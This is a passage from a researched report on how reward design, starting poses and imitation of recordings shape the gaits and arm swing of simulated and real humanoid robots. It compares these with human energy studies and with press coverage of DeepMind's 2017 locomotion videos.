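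More frequent feedback therefore improved learning, and describing the stride made it more repeatable. But the study measured distance and reward, not naturalness, and its walker had no arms, so the results give no reason to think that more frequent feedback about forward progress would reduce a humanoid's arm flailing.

### Muscles, effort and pain

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, changed both the body and the reward. They replaced joint motors with simulated muscles and trained four armless bodies, ranging from a planar figure with 18 muscles to three-dimensional ones with 80 and 90. The reward had three parts:

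r = speed − effort − pain.

The speed part of the reward rose to 1 at 1.2 m/s, a comfortable human walking pace, and stayed at 1 at higher speeds. The effort part penalised the cube of muscle activity, abrupt changes in the signals to the muscles, and the number of muscles working above a low level. Halving a muscle's activity cuts its cubed term to an eighth.

Like Yu and colleagues, they found that a strong effort penalty ruined learning if it applied from the start. They solved this by adjusting the penalty instead of helping the body. The program raised the weight on muscle activity while the walker was doing well at its speed task and lowered it when performance dropped.

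But the penalty on muscle activity created a new fault. A walker could bend its knee backwards against the joint limit and stand on the locked leg, which needed little muscle activity. The pain term penalised pressing against joint limits and landing with a force above 1.2 times body weight. Schumacher and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, and leg movement was least human-like without the pain term. They also tried a constant effort penalty, a metabolic energy cost and a cost-of-transport reward. Some of these produced low muscle activity but movement further from human data. The researchers suspect that saving energy is not enough to produce a human-like gait when the learning algorithm is so flexible.

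The researchers measured how closely each walker matched people by calculating the share of the gait cycle in which its movement stayed within one standard deviation of human data. The two simpler bodies reached 67% and 73%, and the bodies with 90 and 80 muscles reached 50% and 43%. These figures are favourable because the researchers picked the most human-like policy from ten seeds for each body. They also used human data to tune the penalty weights, but not during training.

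The planar walker covered an average of 10.4 metres on uneven ground that was not included in its training. A controller built from hand-designed reflexes covered 2.5 metres on the same body, although it matched human movement about as closely. Controllers that produce similarly natural gaits on flat ground can therefore differ in how well they handle uneven ground.

For a separate running task, Schumacher and colleagues removed the effort penalty and rewarded speed without a cap. The runners often crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped, so the team added a penalty for collisions between the legs. The 80-muscle runner also swung its torso strongly from side to side. The team thought that giving the model arms, or rewarding a steady head, might reduce such faults.

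The muscles' own contribution is unclear because the comparison included no matching body with ordinary motors. The 90-muscle body looked more natural than the 80-muscle one, which is about equally complex, but the two had different muscle layouts and ran in different simulators.

### The same reward from a different starting pose

Merel and colleagues changed the gait without changing the reward. Their humanoid, with 56 motor-driven joint movements, was rewarded for running forward, staying up and keeping to the middle of the track, with a small penalty for effort. Each training episode began from a random pose in one condition and from a randomly chosen motion-capture pose in the other.

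The humanoid that started from random poses learned an extremely unnatural sideways skip, while the one that started from human poses learned a gait that was still awkward but looked much more like running. Merel and colleagues called the effect "both dramatic and reliable", though they judged it by eye and did not report the two gaits' returns.

This is some of the clearest evidence that the search affects style, because the reward formula was the same in both conditions and so can't explain the difference between the skip and the run. Starting in a runner's pose probably meant that early attempts already had one leg forward and the torso facing down the track, and training then improved on them. The remaining awkwardness suggests that a good starting pose was not enough to produce a natural run.

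### Adding examples of human movement

The main purpose of that 2017 paper was to train humanoids by imitation. Merel and colleagues used a second neural network, called a discriminator, which learns to tell recorded human movement from the humanoid's. Training repeats three steps:

1. The humanoid moves under its current policy, and the program records what it does.
2. The discriminator gives each moment a probability D that it came from a human recording. The humanoid's reward is −log(1 − D), and the program updates the policy to earn more of it.
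3. The discriminator trains on both sets of movement to get better at telling them apart.

A moment that the discriminator rates 10% likely to be human earns about 0.1 points, one rated 50% earns 0.7, and one rated 90% earns 2.3. As the humanoid improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences, which then affect the reward.

When the discriminator compared joint angles, the humanoid moved jerkily, especially in the arms. Merel and colleagues suspected that small errors added up along the chain of joints from torso to hand. They instead gave the discriminator the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis, along with the body's speed and rotation. The humanoid then moved much better, and less than 30 seconds of recorded walking was enough to train it.

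The method can copy whatever style it is given. The team trained one humanoid to walk as if drunk and another to walk like a chicken, each from a single clip of about ten seconds. Some clips did not work, and the team had to judge the results by eye.

*DeepMimic*, published the following year, used a formula in place of the discriminator. Peng and colleagues combined an imitation reward I with a task reward G:

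r = 0.7 I + 0.3 G,

I = 0.65 (joint angles) + 0.10 (joint speeds) + 0.15 (hands and feet) + 0.10 (centre of mass).

Each part in brackets is 1 for a perfect match with the recording at that moment and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The joint-angle part is exp(−2 × the sum of squared errors in radians). If the humanoid matches the recording perfectly except that it holds one straight arm about 57 degrees (1 radian) too high, the joint-angle part falls from 1 to 0.14. The part for hands and feet drops almost to 0 because the hand is so far from its target. In total, the humanoid loses about 0.5 points out of a possible 1, so arm posture is one of the things that most affect an imitation reward. In DeepMind's obstacle-course reward, by contrast, pushing every arm motor to its limit reduced a fast runner's reward by about 3%.

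Imitation did not always improve performance on the task. Peng and colleagues trained one humanoid to throw a ball at a target and another to hit a target with a spinning kick, and tested each policy 100 times.

| | Imitation and task | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick hits the target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Ball hits the target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

With only the task reward, the throwing humanoid ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. This was awkward but worked more often than a proper pitch. The humanoid had apparently failed to master the kick without a recording to learn from. So an example can lead the search to a better solution or rule out an ugly one that scores well.

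A humanoid can score well on a detailed imitation reward while obviously failing to perform the move. Peng and colleagues normally started episodes at random points in the recording, so the humanoid experienced the middle of a backflip before it could jump into one. When they started every episode at the beginning, the return fell only from 0.79 to 0.73, but the humanoid made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of turning over in the air. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though the team says the behaviour was consistent across several.

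*DeepMimic* makes the humanoid match one moment of a recording at a time, so someone has to choose a suitable clip and keep the movement in step with it. To avoid this, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) returned to the discriminator in *AMP* (adversarial motion priors). The discriminator scores how much short transitions from one state to the next resemble anything in a collection of clips. The program adds this style score to a simple task reward, such as one for forward progress.

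With *AMP*, the humanoid can run, jump or roll when the course requires it, without a planner to select the clip. Earlier discriminator methods, including that of Merel and colleagues, had produced lower-quality movement than direct tracking, but *AMP* reported quality comparable to the best tracking methods. A waving arm would lower the discriminator's score if nobody in the clips moved that way, but not if the clips included people waving as they ran.

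### Too much imitation or too little

Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of imitation for a simulated humanoid with 23 motors, including those in the arms and torso. The robot imitated examples from an optimisation program that calculated efficient walking movements for its own body, so the study also shows that imitation doesn't require recordings of people.

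Researchers trained three gaits with PPO. The first used only an imitation reward. The second added rewards for following speed commands and penalties for such things as torque and a tilted body. The third kept the speed rewards and penalties but had no imitation reward. Fifty-one people rated videos of the three gaits, and the researchers tested each robot in a second simulator with 300 pushes of each kind.

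| | Imitation only | Balanced | No imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, median out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Coordination of legs and upper body, median out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Recovery from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| Recovery from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovery from both at once | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Cost of transport | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

When imitation had too little weight in the reward, the robot quickly earned reward by following the speed commands, but its imitation score stopped improving and its movement looked unnatural. When imitation had too much weight, the robot walked well on flat ground but could not depart from the example to handle pushes or rough terrain. The team adjusted the weights until imitation and following the speed commands contributed about equally to the reward throughout training.

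Chaikovskaya and colleagues describe the balanced gait as nearly as robust as the one without imitation. Their results for twisting pushes support this, but after straight pushes the robot without imitation recovered twice as often as the one with the balanced gait. The robots were also commanded to stand still during these tests, so the results don't show how well each would recover mid-stride.

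The energy results also count against the idea that a larger effort penalty is enough. The balanced robot and the one without imitation had the same weight on torque, but the one without imitation had smaller speed rewards, so its torque penalty was relatively larger. It still used almost 70% more energy per metre. Imitating the examples seems to have led training to an efficient gait that it did not reach with the penalty alone. The comparison is imperfect because the balanced robot also had a penalty six times as large for abrupt changes in its commands, and the study shows only one trained policy for each gait.

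Ratings like these could also become part of the reward. In preference-based reward learning, people watch two clips and choose the better one, and a program fits a score R to their choices, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the formula predicts that viewers will prefer clip A 73% of the time. Training then rewards the humanoid for a high score. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, could choose between the clips instead of people. Such a reward could penalise waving arms without a formula for good posture or a recording to copy. Any inconsistency in the judgements, such as the raters' disagreement about naturalness in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, would carry over into the reward. A preference for tidy-looking clips could also make the humanoid less robust,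 as imitation did here, unless the viewers saw it being pushed.

### The changes side by side

The studies used different bodies, rewards and algorithms, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable between rows.

| What changed | Effect on gait | Effect on speed or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Control cost at a quarter from step 500 (Jackson and Channon) | One leg passed the other in a high-performing gait | Median speed more than doubled; no benefit at medium to high noise |
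| Stricter balance rule (Jackson and Channon) | One high-performing humanoid dragged a leg and pumped an arm | Median speed more than doubled; no benefit at medium to high noise |
| Both of these changes (Jackson and Channon) | Wide shuffles and one-legged drags | Median speed more than doubled; much better under noise |
| Temporary assistance and a mirror term (Yu and colleagues) | More symmetric, with less torque; arms relaxed in walking and swinging in running | Faster learning; without assistance the bodies fell or stood still |
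| Mirrored training data (Kidziński and colleagues) | Both legs worked, instead of one following the other | Best score rose from 30.90 to 38.46 |
| Forward reward at every step (Harnack and colleagues) | Not measured | Faster learning and longer distances |
| Muscles, with effort and pain penalties (Schumacher and colleagues) | Closer to human leg movement, less so in the most complex bodies | Planar walker went four times as far on uneven ground as a reflex controller |
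| Starting poses from motion capture (Merel and colleagues) | An awkward run in place of a sideways skip | Not reported |
| Imitation of a recording added to a task (Peng and colleagues) | A proper pitch in place of running with the ball | Throwing success fell from 93% to 75%; kicking success rose from 55% to 99% |
| Imitation of calculated movements (Chaikovskaya and colleagues) | Naturalness rose from 2.3 to 3.6 in the balanced version | Less energy per metre, but recovery from straight pushes fell from 58% to 29% |

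## Arm movement in people and in humanoid robots

A person who walks with an awkward arm swing burns extra energy, and researchers can estimate how much by measuring the person's oxygen use. These measurements give some idea of how strongly a living body favours ordinary arm movement. In a simulator, an awkward swing matters only if it lowers the reward. Work on humanoid robots shows what engineers add to the reward when a learned gait has to run on real motors.

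### Walking with the arms still, bound or out of step

In normal walking, each arm swings forward with the opposite leg. *Dynamic arm swinging in human walking* (Collins, Adamczyk and Kuo, 2009) measured how much energy ten people used when they walked normally and when they changed their arm movement. Holding the arms still by choice raised energy use by 12%. Binding them to the sides raised it by 7%, and swinging each arm forward with the leg on its own side raised it by 26%.

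De Graaf, Hubert and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of arm swing on cost of transport during walking*, repeated these conditions with 12 people on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s and added three sizes of exaggerated swing. They lost the oxygen data for three people, so their energy figures cover nine. They also measured the body's angular momentum about the vertical axis (the twist that the swinging legs produce) and the twisting moment between the feet and the ground.

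| Arms | Energy (Collins and colleagues) | Energy (de Graaf and colleagues) | Body twist (de Graaf and colleagues) | Ground moment (de Graaf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound to the sides | +7% | +3.9%* | +54% | +21% |
| Held still | +12% | +3.9%* | +57% | +16% |
| Each arm forward with the leg on its own side | +26% | +15% | +88% | +54% |
| Slightly larger swing | Not tested | Slightly lower* | −17%* | −12%* |
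| Larger swing | Not tested | No significant change | −28% | −22% |
| Largest swing | Not tested | +17.5% | −8%* | −26% |

All changes are relative to normal walking, and an asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

The swinging legs twist the body, and this twist has to reverse direction at every step. Arms that swing opposite to the legs help reverse it. If the arms stop swinging, the legs have to push harder against the ground to turn the body back, which takes more muscular effort. Swinging the arms in the wrong phase is worse than not swinging them, because they then add to the twist from the legs.

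The two groups agree on this ranking but not on how much more energy people use when they walk with their arms still. Collins and colleagues found that holding the arms still took more energy than having them bound, possibly because of the effort of keeping them in place. De Graaf and colleagues found no difference between the two, but with nine participants they could easily have missed one of a few per cent. They also cite an earlier experiment in which walking with folded arms raised energy use by 7.7%. Overall, keeping the arms still seems to raise energy use by somewhere between 4% and 12%.

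People who swung their arms more than usual reduced the twist of the body by up to 28%, but they did not use significantly less energy, and at the largest swing they used much more. De Graaf and colleagues attribute this to the arms themselves, because lifting an arm higher takes more effort against gravity and adds less and less horizontal movement. Five of the 12 participants swung so hard that their bodies twisted the opposite way, and four ended up with more twist than normal, in some cases because they kept their arms in front of them or lost the rhythm.

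Healthy people therefore use close to the least energy when they walk with a normal arm swing, although that swing doesn't produce the least twist. Walking with a slightly larger swing took about the same energy, so energy use varies fairly little near the normal swing and rises sharply only when the arms are badly out of phase or the swing is very large.

Arm swing may save energy partly by helping people keep their balance. According to *The effects of arm swing amplitude and lower-limb asymmetry on gait stability*, Ortega and colleagues found that people walking without swinging their arms needed less extra energy when a device steadied them from side to side. That suggests some of the extra energy had gone into staying balanced, which the body's twist alone would not explain.

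### How much of the swing comes from muscle

Swinging the arms while walking takes little effort, so it reduces the saving only slightly. Collins and colleagues found that normal swing needed very little torque at the shoulder. At a walking speed of about 1.1 m/s, the rear part of the shoulder muscle works at under 5% of its maximum and the biceps at under 0.5%, according to *Using a simple rope-pulley system*.

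A pendulum calculation makes this plausible. A straight arm about 0.6 metres long, treated as a uniform rod, takes roughly 1.3 seconds to swing freely back and forth. A person walking at 1.25 m/s takes about 1.1 seconds for a full stride. The legs and trunk therefore shake the arm at close to its natural rhythm, so small pushes are enough to keep it swinging. At a typical running rhythm of 1.4 strides per second, a straight arm would need about seven times as much torque as in walking to swing through the same angle. Runners bend their elbows, which shortens the pendulum and reduces the torque needed.

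In *Control and function of arm swing in human walking and running*, Pontzer, Holloway and colleagues (2009) proposed that the arms are passive dampers in running too. On this account, the legs turn the pelvis, the pelvis turns the shoulders, and the arms lag behind and oppose the movement. The team measured energy use and shoulder muscle activity in ten adults on a treadmill with normal arm swing, with arms folded, and with weights at the elbows. They point out that a passive mechanism would have the advantage of adjusting itself, because moving the legs faster would automatically move the arms faster.

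*Active Arm Swing During Running Improves Rotational Stability of the Upper Body* (2025) reports a different finding for running. In its computer model of muscles and bones, active arm swing reduced both the turning of the torso and the energy used. The two views are partly compatible, because the legs can start the swing while the muscles adjust its size and timing. De Graaf and colleagues conclude from earlier work on walking that both contribute, since the swing becomes smaller without muscle activity. Yu and colleagues' simulated humanoid let its arms hang while walking and drove them while running, much as the 2025 model would predict.

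People's shoulder muscles keep firing in rhythm when they walk with their arms bound, perhaps because nerve circuits in the spinal cord link the arms to the legs. So even in people, muscle activity in the arms doesn't prove that the activity is useful at that moment.

### Running with the hands on the head

*The metabolic cost of human running* (Arellano and Kram, 2014) compared running with normal arm swing to running with the arms held still in three positions. Running with the hands behind the back took 3% more energy than running with normal arm swing, with the arms across the chest 9% more, and with the hands on top of the head 13% more. The runners also turned their shoulders and pelvis further when they could not swing their arms.

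A runner with relaxed arms behind the back uses little extra energy, so the swing itself may save only a few per cent. Most of the 13% increase with hands on the head probably comes from the posture, including the effort of holding the arms up. This is the closest human counterpart to the simulated humanoids that run with their arms overhead. It is clearly a bad posture for a person, though the runners could still run in it.

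Under DeepMind's 2017 reward, the torque penalty would be roughly 0.105 points per step if all 21 of the humanoid's motors worked at half effort. If a bad arm movement raised this penalty by 26%, the largest increase in metabolic energy use that Collins and colleagues measured in walkers, the humanoid would lose another 0.027 points per step, as much as it would lose by running 0.03 m/s more slowly. This is only an analogy, because the penalty is based on squared motor commands rather than metabolic energy. But it suggests that the reward would only slightly discourage bad arm movement, even if the simulated body had human mechanics and the movement were as wasteful as it is in people.

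### An arm swing that emerged on a robot

Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (*Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Transformers*, 2023) trained a controller for Digit, a 45-kilogram robot about 1.6 metres tall with four motors in each arm. They used PPO in simulation, then ran the controller on the real robot without further training. The robot walked with an arm swing much like a person's, and its right arm came forward as its left leg lifted. The researchers had given the controller no recorded or calculated arm movement to follow.

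Six of the 14 terms in the researchers' reward acted directly on the arms, so the arm swing they describe as emergent was emergent in only one sense.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Effect on the arms |
|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | Rewards matching the commanded forward and sideways speed | Indirect |
| Turning speed | Rewards matching the commanded rate of turn | Indirect: swinging arms can reduce unwanted turning |
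| Body motion | Penalises bobbing, rolling and pitching | Indirect |
| Body tilt | Penalises leaning | Indirect |
| Body height | Penalises dropping below 1 metre | None |
| Time in the air | Penalises having both feet off the ground | None |
| Foot force | Penalises contact force above a limit | None |
| Foot path | Penalises departures from a planned path for each foot | Indirect: sets the rhythm of the legs |
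| Torque | Penalises the squared torque at the joints | Direct |
| Joint acceleration | Penalises shaking | Direct |
| Change in action | Penalises large changes from one command to the next | Direct |
| Smoothness of targets | Penalises sudden changes in where each joint is told to go | Direct |
| Joint position | Penalises selected joints for leaving a neutral position | Direct |
| Collision | Penalises the robot for hitting itself or its base, and ends the episode | Direct |

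The joint-position term is the one that comes nearest to a rule about posture. It adds up

αⱼ (qⱼ − q₀ⱼ)²

over the selected joints, where qⱼ is the angle of joint j in radians, q₀ⱼ is its neutral angle and αⱼ is its weight. The weights differ a great deal.

| Joint movement | Weight | Penalty at 30 degrees from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder, out to the side or twisting | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Elbow | 1.0 | 0.27 |
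| Hip, out to the side or twisting | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Shoulder or hip, forward and back | 0.1 | 0.03 |

For the same angle, moving the arm out to the side incurs 20 times the penalty of moving it forward. The reward therefore penalizes arm movement lightly in only one direction, the one in which people swing their arms. An arm that sticks out sideways at 90 degrees would incur a penalty of about 4.9, and the torque-only rewards of DeepMind and Gymnasium have no comparable penalty. Because forward movement is penalized lightly, some strange postures would still incur fairly small penalties. If the neutral arm hangs straight down and the joint can turn far enough, raising the arm forward until it points at the ceiling incurs about the same penalty as moving it 40 degrees to the side.

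These figures are the size of the penalty before the program weights it against the other terms. Radosavovic and colleagues don't give those overall weights in the 2023 paper, so readers can't calculate how much speed the robot would give up to keep its arms in.

The reward sets a path and rhythm for the feet, but no term sets the timing of the arms. Whether an arm swings with the opposite leg or with the leg on the same side affects the reward only through torque, balance and turning. Arm timing is therefore the most clearly emergent part of the result, and the human experiments give a good reason for it.

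It's less clear which terms produced the swing. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (Peng, Bao and Zhou, 2025) describes the swing in a later version of this work as a side effect of minimising energy. The torque term may well have contributed, but it acted alongside the posture, smoothness and balance terms, and the 2023 experiments did not test the effect of removing any of these terms. Training without the torque penalty would test the energy explanation, and setting the shoulder weights to zero would show whether the arms still swing forward and back or start to drift outwards.

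Radosavovic and colleagues say that their controller relies on arm swing for balance, but in one test the real robot completed its walk with a loaded rubbish bag hanging from one arm. They take this as a sign that the controller adapted to the load. It could equally mean that the robot needed arm swing less than they thought, at least when walking slowly on flat ground.

The robot was not perfectly symmetrical either, and moved sideways to the left better than to the right. Adding reward terms removes the faults that the designers thought of, but none of this robot's many terms compared left with right.

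### Rewards for angular momentum

Peng, Bao and Zhou rewarded the mechanical effect of the arms rather than using a posture penalty to specify where the arms should be. Lee, Jeon and Kim did the same with the separate arm policy described earlier. The idea draws on human measurements such as those in *Angular momentum in human walking*, for which Herr and Popovic (2008) studied ten people using a 16-segment model of the body. They proposed that walkers keep the angular momentum of the whole body close to zero about all three axes, and the ground forces they calculated on that assumption closely matched the measured ones.

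For the Unitree G1 robot, Peng, Bao and Zhou used

R = −L² − 0.4 (L_left − L_right)²,

where L is the angular momentum of the whole body about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the contributions of the two arms. The first part penalises twist in the body as a whole. The purpose of the second part is less obvious. When one arm swings forward and the other swings back, they twist the body in the same direction, because they are on opposite sides of it. Their contributions are then equal and the difference is zero. When both arms swing forward together, their contributions have opposite signs and the difference is large.

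Suppose that the legs contribute +1 at some moment. The units are arbitrary and the example ignores the torso.

| Arm movement | Left arm | Right arm | Whole body | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal alternating swing | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One arm pumping, the other still | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Both arms still | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both arms swinging forward together | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | −1.4 |
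| Alternating swing in the wrong phase | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | −4 |

Normal swing, still arms and wrong-phase swing rank in the same order as in the energy measurements on people. The second part also deals with a runner that pumps only one arm. One arm swinging hard enough could cancel the twist of the legs as well as two arms, so a reward for low twist alone would not distinguish one-armed from two-armed swing.

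The formula measures movement, so it can miss odd postures. For a given leg movement, it scores arms held still overhead about the same as arms held still at the sides. A robot can also earn a high score by taking small steps that produce little twist. Other parts of the reward, such as those for following the commanded speed, have to prevent this.

Zero twist may not be the most efficient target. People who swung their arms further than normal had less twist but no significant energy saving, and the largest swing took far more energy. A reward that consisted only of the momentum formula could push a robot towards similarly large swings. Peng, Bao and Zhou also included a term for arm energy, which should stop the arms from working too hard for a small reduction in twist. The balance between the two terms depends on weights that people have to choose.

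In simulation, the robot followed commanded speeds from 0 to 3 m/s, and its arms and legs contributed roughly equal and opposite angular momentum. On the real robot, the researchers showed standing, walking and the change from walking to standing, but not running. The momentum term was meant to make the arms and legs cancel each other's angular momentum, but the researchers did not train a version without the term, so the G1 might have swung its arms in a similar way for other reasons, as Digit did. Lee, Jeon and Kim's comparison of robots with and without a momentum reward is more informative on this point.

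### Examples of human walking, for some gaits

The robotics company Figure took a more direct approach and rewarded its Figure 02 robot for copying people. Its *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a reward-trained policy may settle on a poor strategy that lacks the heel strikes, toe push-offs and arm swing in time with the legs that characterize human walking. So the company rewarded the robot for matching recorded or constructed paths of human walking, and added reward terms for speed, power consumption and robustness to pushes and rough ground.

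Figure trained one network on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, then ran it without adjustment on ten real robots, which its video shows walking. This is good evidence that a human-like walk learned in simulation can work on real robots, and that it doesn't depend on one well-tuned machine. The results don't show that the human-like walk is better. Figure published no energy measurements and no comparison with a robot trained without the human examples, and it describes the style as a "preference" that it adds to the training.

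Walking is also the easiest case for this approach, since recordings of people walking are plentiful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, used human examples for some gaits and left them out for others. Their robot is a lower body with 12 joints and no arms, so the work bears on style in general and says nothing about arm swing. They used adversarial motion priors and combined the discriminator's style score with the task reward:

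r = (1 − β) r_prior + β r_task.

The score r_prior can reach at most α, so the prior can add at most (1 − β)α points to a time step.

| Gait | α | β | Most the prior can add per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Goose-stepping has the strongest prior because a straight, high leg defines the gait. Wu and colleagues argue that the prior would limit the robot in running and jumping. They had few suitable recordings, and a discriminator trained mostly on moderate movement gives low scores to the large, fast movements that a jump requires. They expect that a strong prior would turn running into something like a fast walk.

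This is a reasonable argument, but their experiments don't settle it. They write in the abstract that, on all five gaits, selective use of the prior beat using it everywhere. The comparison they describe in detail is between goose-stepping with a prior and jumping without one. Those tasks have different rewards, so the effect of the prior can't be separated from that of the gait. For running, they predict the prior's effect but don't show it. The robot ran successfully in an estimated 96% of attempts without the prior and walked successfully in 95% with it, which shows that both set-ups work.

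Even without the human recordings, the runner was not free to choose any style, because its reward still favoured a repeating pattern for the hips and knees. The researchers had written this pattern as a sine wave, with a cycle of 0.4 seconds instead of the 0.8 seconds used for walking. The runners in DeepMind's videos had neither human recordings nor a designed pattern to follow.

### Is human likeness the right target?

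Engineers who want humanoid robots to move like people have practical reasons as well as aesthetic ones. Peng, Bao and Zhou argue on mechanical grounds that a straight supporting knee, arms that swing opposite to the legs and a smooth step from heel to toe improve balance and save energy. On this view, odd posture in a robot is often a sign of wasted energy. A robot that walks with its knees bent, for example, has to use its motors to hold itself up at every step.

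The energy argument is strongest for human bodies, where experiments have measured the savings from arm swing. Chaikovskaya and colleagues' simulated robot also saved energy by imitating example gaits, but those gaits were calculated for its own body, so the result supports copying an efficient gait more than copying a person.

Violent movement wears a robot's hardware, which is a reason to avoid it whatever it looks like. Radosavovic and colleagues penalised torque partly to protect the hardware, and they limited the force on the feet. Abrupt arm movements made one of Seo and colleagues' gaits unfit for a real robot. A designer can penalise torque, foot force and abrupt arm movements directly, but the resulting motion may be gentle on the motors without being particularly humanlike.

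Much of the argument about safety doesn't depend on human likeness either. A robot that walks through a corridor with both arms stretched out takes up more than twice the width it needs and puts its hands where they could hit people. An arm that stays close to the torso and moves smoothly is safer. Penalizing how far the hands reach would address this more reliably than a general preference for human style, which would also permit the sudden gestures people make. Human likeness may still help because people are used to predicting where another walker's hands and feet will go next, which would matter most in a crowded place.

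People may be more willing to work beside a robot whose movement looks familiar, but the video ratings in the earlier studies don't establish this. Viewers rated how natural or human-like a movement was, and a viewer can find a gait odd without minding it. Someone standing next to a 45-kilogram machine may also judge it differently from someone watching a clip.

The main objection to making robots move like people is that a robot does not have a human body. Peng, Bao and Zhou favour human principles but point out that recordings of people fit robots badly when limb proportions, joint limits and the distribution of mass differ. For example, the pendulum calculation gives a freely swinging 0.6-metre arm a period of about 1.3 seconds and a 0.4-metre arm a period of about 1.0 seconds. A short robot that copied the timing of a tall person's arms would therefore have to work against the natural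 rhythm of its arms.

Human and robot joints also differ. A person can let the shoulder go slack, and the arm then swings almost by itself. Many learned controllers, including those for Digit and the G1, set a target angle for each joint, and a motor pushes the joint towards it. If the motor is stiff or hard to turn from outside, the arm won't swing freely when the body moves. The robot then has to drive every swing, and it may save energy by keeping its arms still. The 12% figure that Collins and colleagues measured for people who held their arms still while walking can't be applied to such a robot.

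An experiment on people supports the same point about mechanics. In *Using a simple rope-pulley system*, researchers connected walkers' arms to their legs and to the treadmill with ropes and pulleys. The walkers used their arm muscles three to six times as much as in normal walking, yet their net energy use fell by 17% because pulling with the arms reduced the work of the legs. Part of the help came from the moving treadmill belt, so energy use would probably not fall as much off the treadmill. Still, changing the mechanical link between arms and legs was enough to make vigorous arm work reduce energy use, without any change to the walkers' bodies.

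Imitating people may also make a robot less capable. Imitation made Chaikovskaya and colleagues' robot worse at recovering from straight pushes, and Wu and colleagues didn't use human examples for running and jumping because they feared a similar restriction. A robot that must catch itself after a shove may need to throw its arms out in a way that no recording of walking contains. People also do this when they stumble, so a prior built only from calm walking is a poor model of human movement too.

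Much of this dispute depends on what a designer means by human-like. Copying joint angles from a recording gives the robot movements suited to the recorded person's proportions. Rewarding a mechanical effect, such as low twist at low effort, lets the robot find movements that suit its own limbs, and these can look different. For example, a robot whose arms are twice as heavy as a person's, with everything else equal, needs only half the swing speed to cancel the twist from the same leg movement. Its arms would look stiff by human standards, but if it copied a human recording exactly, it would swing them too hard.

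## How the press, the public and researchers read the videos

DeepMind announced its locomotion work on 10 July 2017, and within days news sites, blogs and discussion forums had shared the videos. Most journalists told readers that the figure had taught itself to walk, and many added that it looked funny. Few wrote much about the reward. Viewers wondered why the arms waved, and their most common guess, that the training had ignored effort, was wrong. Researchers have instead debated whether a gait like this comes from a fault in the reward, a gap in the simulation or a search that stopped too soon.

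### The figure that taught itself

The Verge, in a report that MacSurfer reproduced, called the work "unavoidably weird and funny" and said everything the figure did was "self-taught". The reporter explained that DeepMind's programmers had only given the figure some virtual sensors and an incentive to move forward, and the computer had worked out the rest. Futurism wrote that the agents had "taught themselves" and said they had "a drive to continue moving forward". The World Economic Forum's *These robots are teaching themselves to walk, run and jump* described a machine that learned "without prior guidance". Scroll.in added in the headline of *Google's Artificial Intelligent 'DeepMind' can now walk* that no one had taught it. In Digital Journal's *AI learns to run, with a wobble*, Tim Sandle concluded that complex problems can be solved "with very little human input".

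The claim that the humanoid taught itself is partly true. Nobody showed it how to jump, and its reward had no term for jumping. Heess and colleagues encouraged this reading when they wrote in DeepMind's blog post that their agents developed complex skills "without receiving specific instructions". But people wrote the reward, decided what counted as a fall, arranged many of the courses so that the obstacles grew harder, and supplied a map of the ground ahead. Readers who hear only that the figure taught itself will probably take the waving arms for the machine's own idea of how to run, and won't look for the cause in the reward, which barely constrained the arms.

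The World Economic Forum's article also covers DeepMind's companion paper on motion capture. The humanoids in that paper learned from recordings of people, so the phrase "without prior guidance" is wrong for them.

Even the more detailed reports described the reward in only a sentence or two. Engadget's article, which survives on downes.ca as *Google DeepMind AI learns to creatively move around obstacles*, said that faster movement earned greater rewards and that DeepMind had added "additional incentives and penalties" for more complex programs, but it didn't list them. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind is teaching an AI how to walk* (2017) gave the goal as "move forward". Neither article mentions the penalty on motor effort, nor do those from Futurism, the World Economic Forum and Digital Journal. A reader of all five would have had no reason to think that waving an arm reduced the humanoid's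 reward.

### Which figure the journalists were looking at

The Verge's examples of self-taught movement include limboing and using a knee to get onto a high wall. Neowin's *Google's AI has taught itself some weird walking techniques in virtual space* attributes the knee trick to the armless planar walker. So a good part of The Verge's evidence for a figure that only had an incentive to move forward comes from the walker, which had the most detailed reward of the three bodies, including a score for posture.

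MobileSyrup described only a stick figure that "somewhat depressingly lacked arms or a head", so readers could not have learned from the article that any of DeepMind's figures waved their arms. Words such as "weird" and "funny" in the coverage are therefore poor evidence of how people reacted to the arms in particular.

Neowin's writer thought the humanoid's legs were fine but that it ran "like a complete fist pumping idiot". The writer also described how it crossed from plank to plank, dragging one foot, hopping sideways on the other and spinning its forward arm like a propeller, and joked that, according to the AI, this was the best way to do it. The video isn't evidence of that, because DeepMind chose its clips for variety. The propeller arm belongs to one trained humanoid, and another may well have crossed faster.

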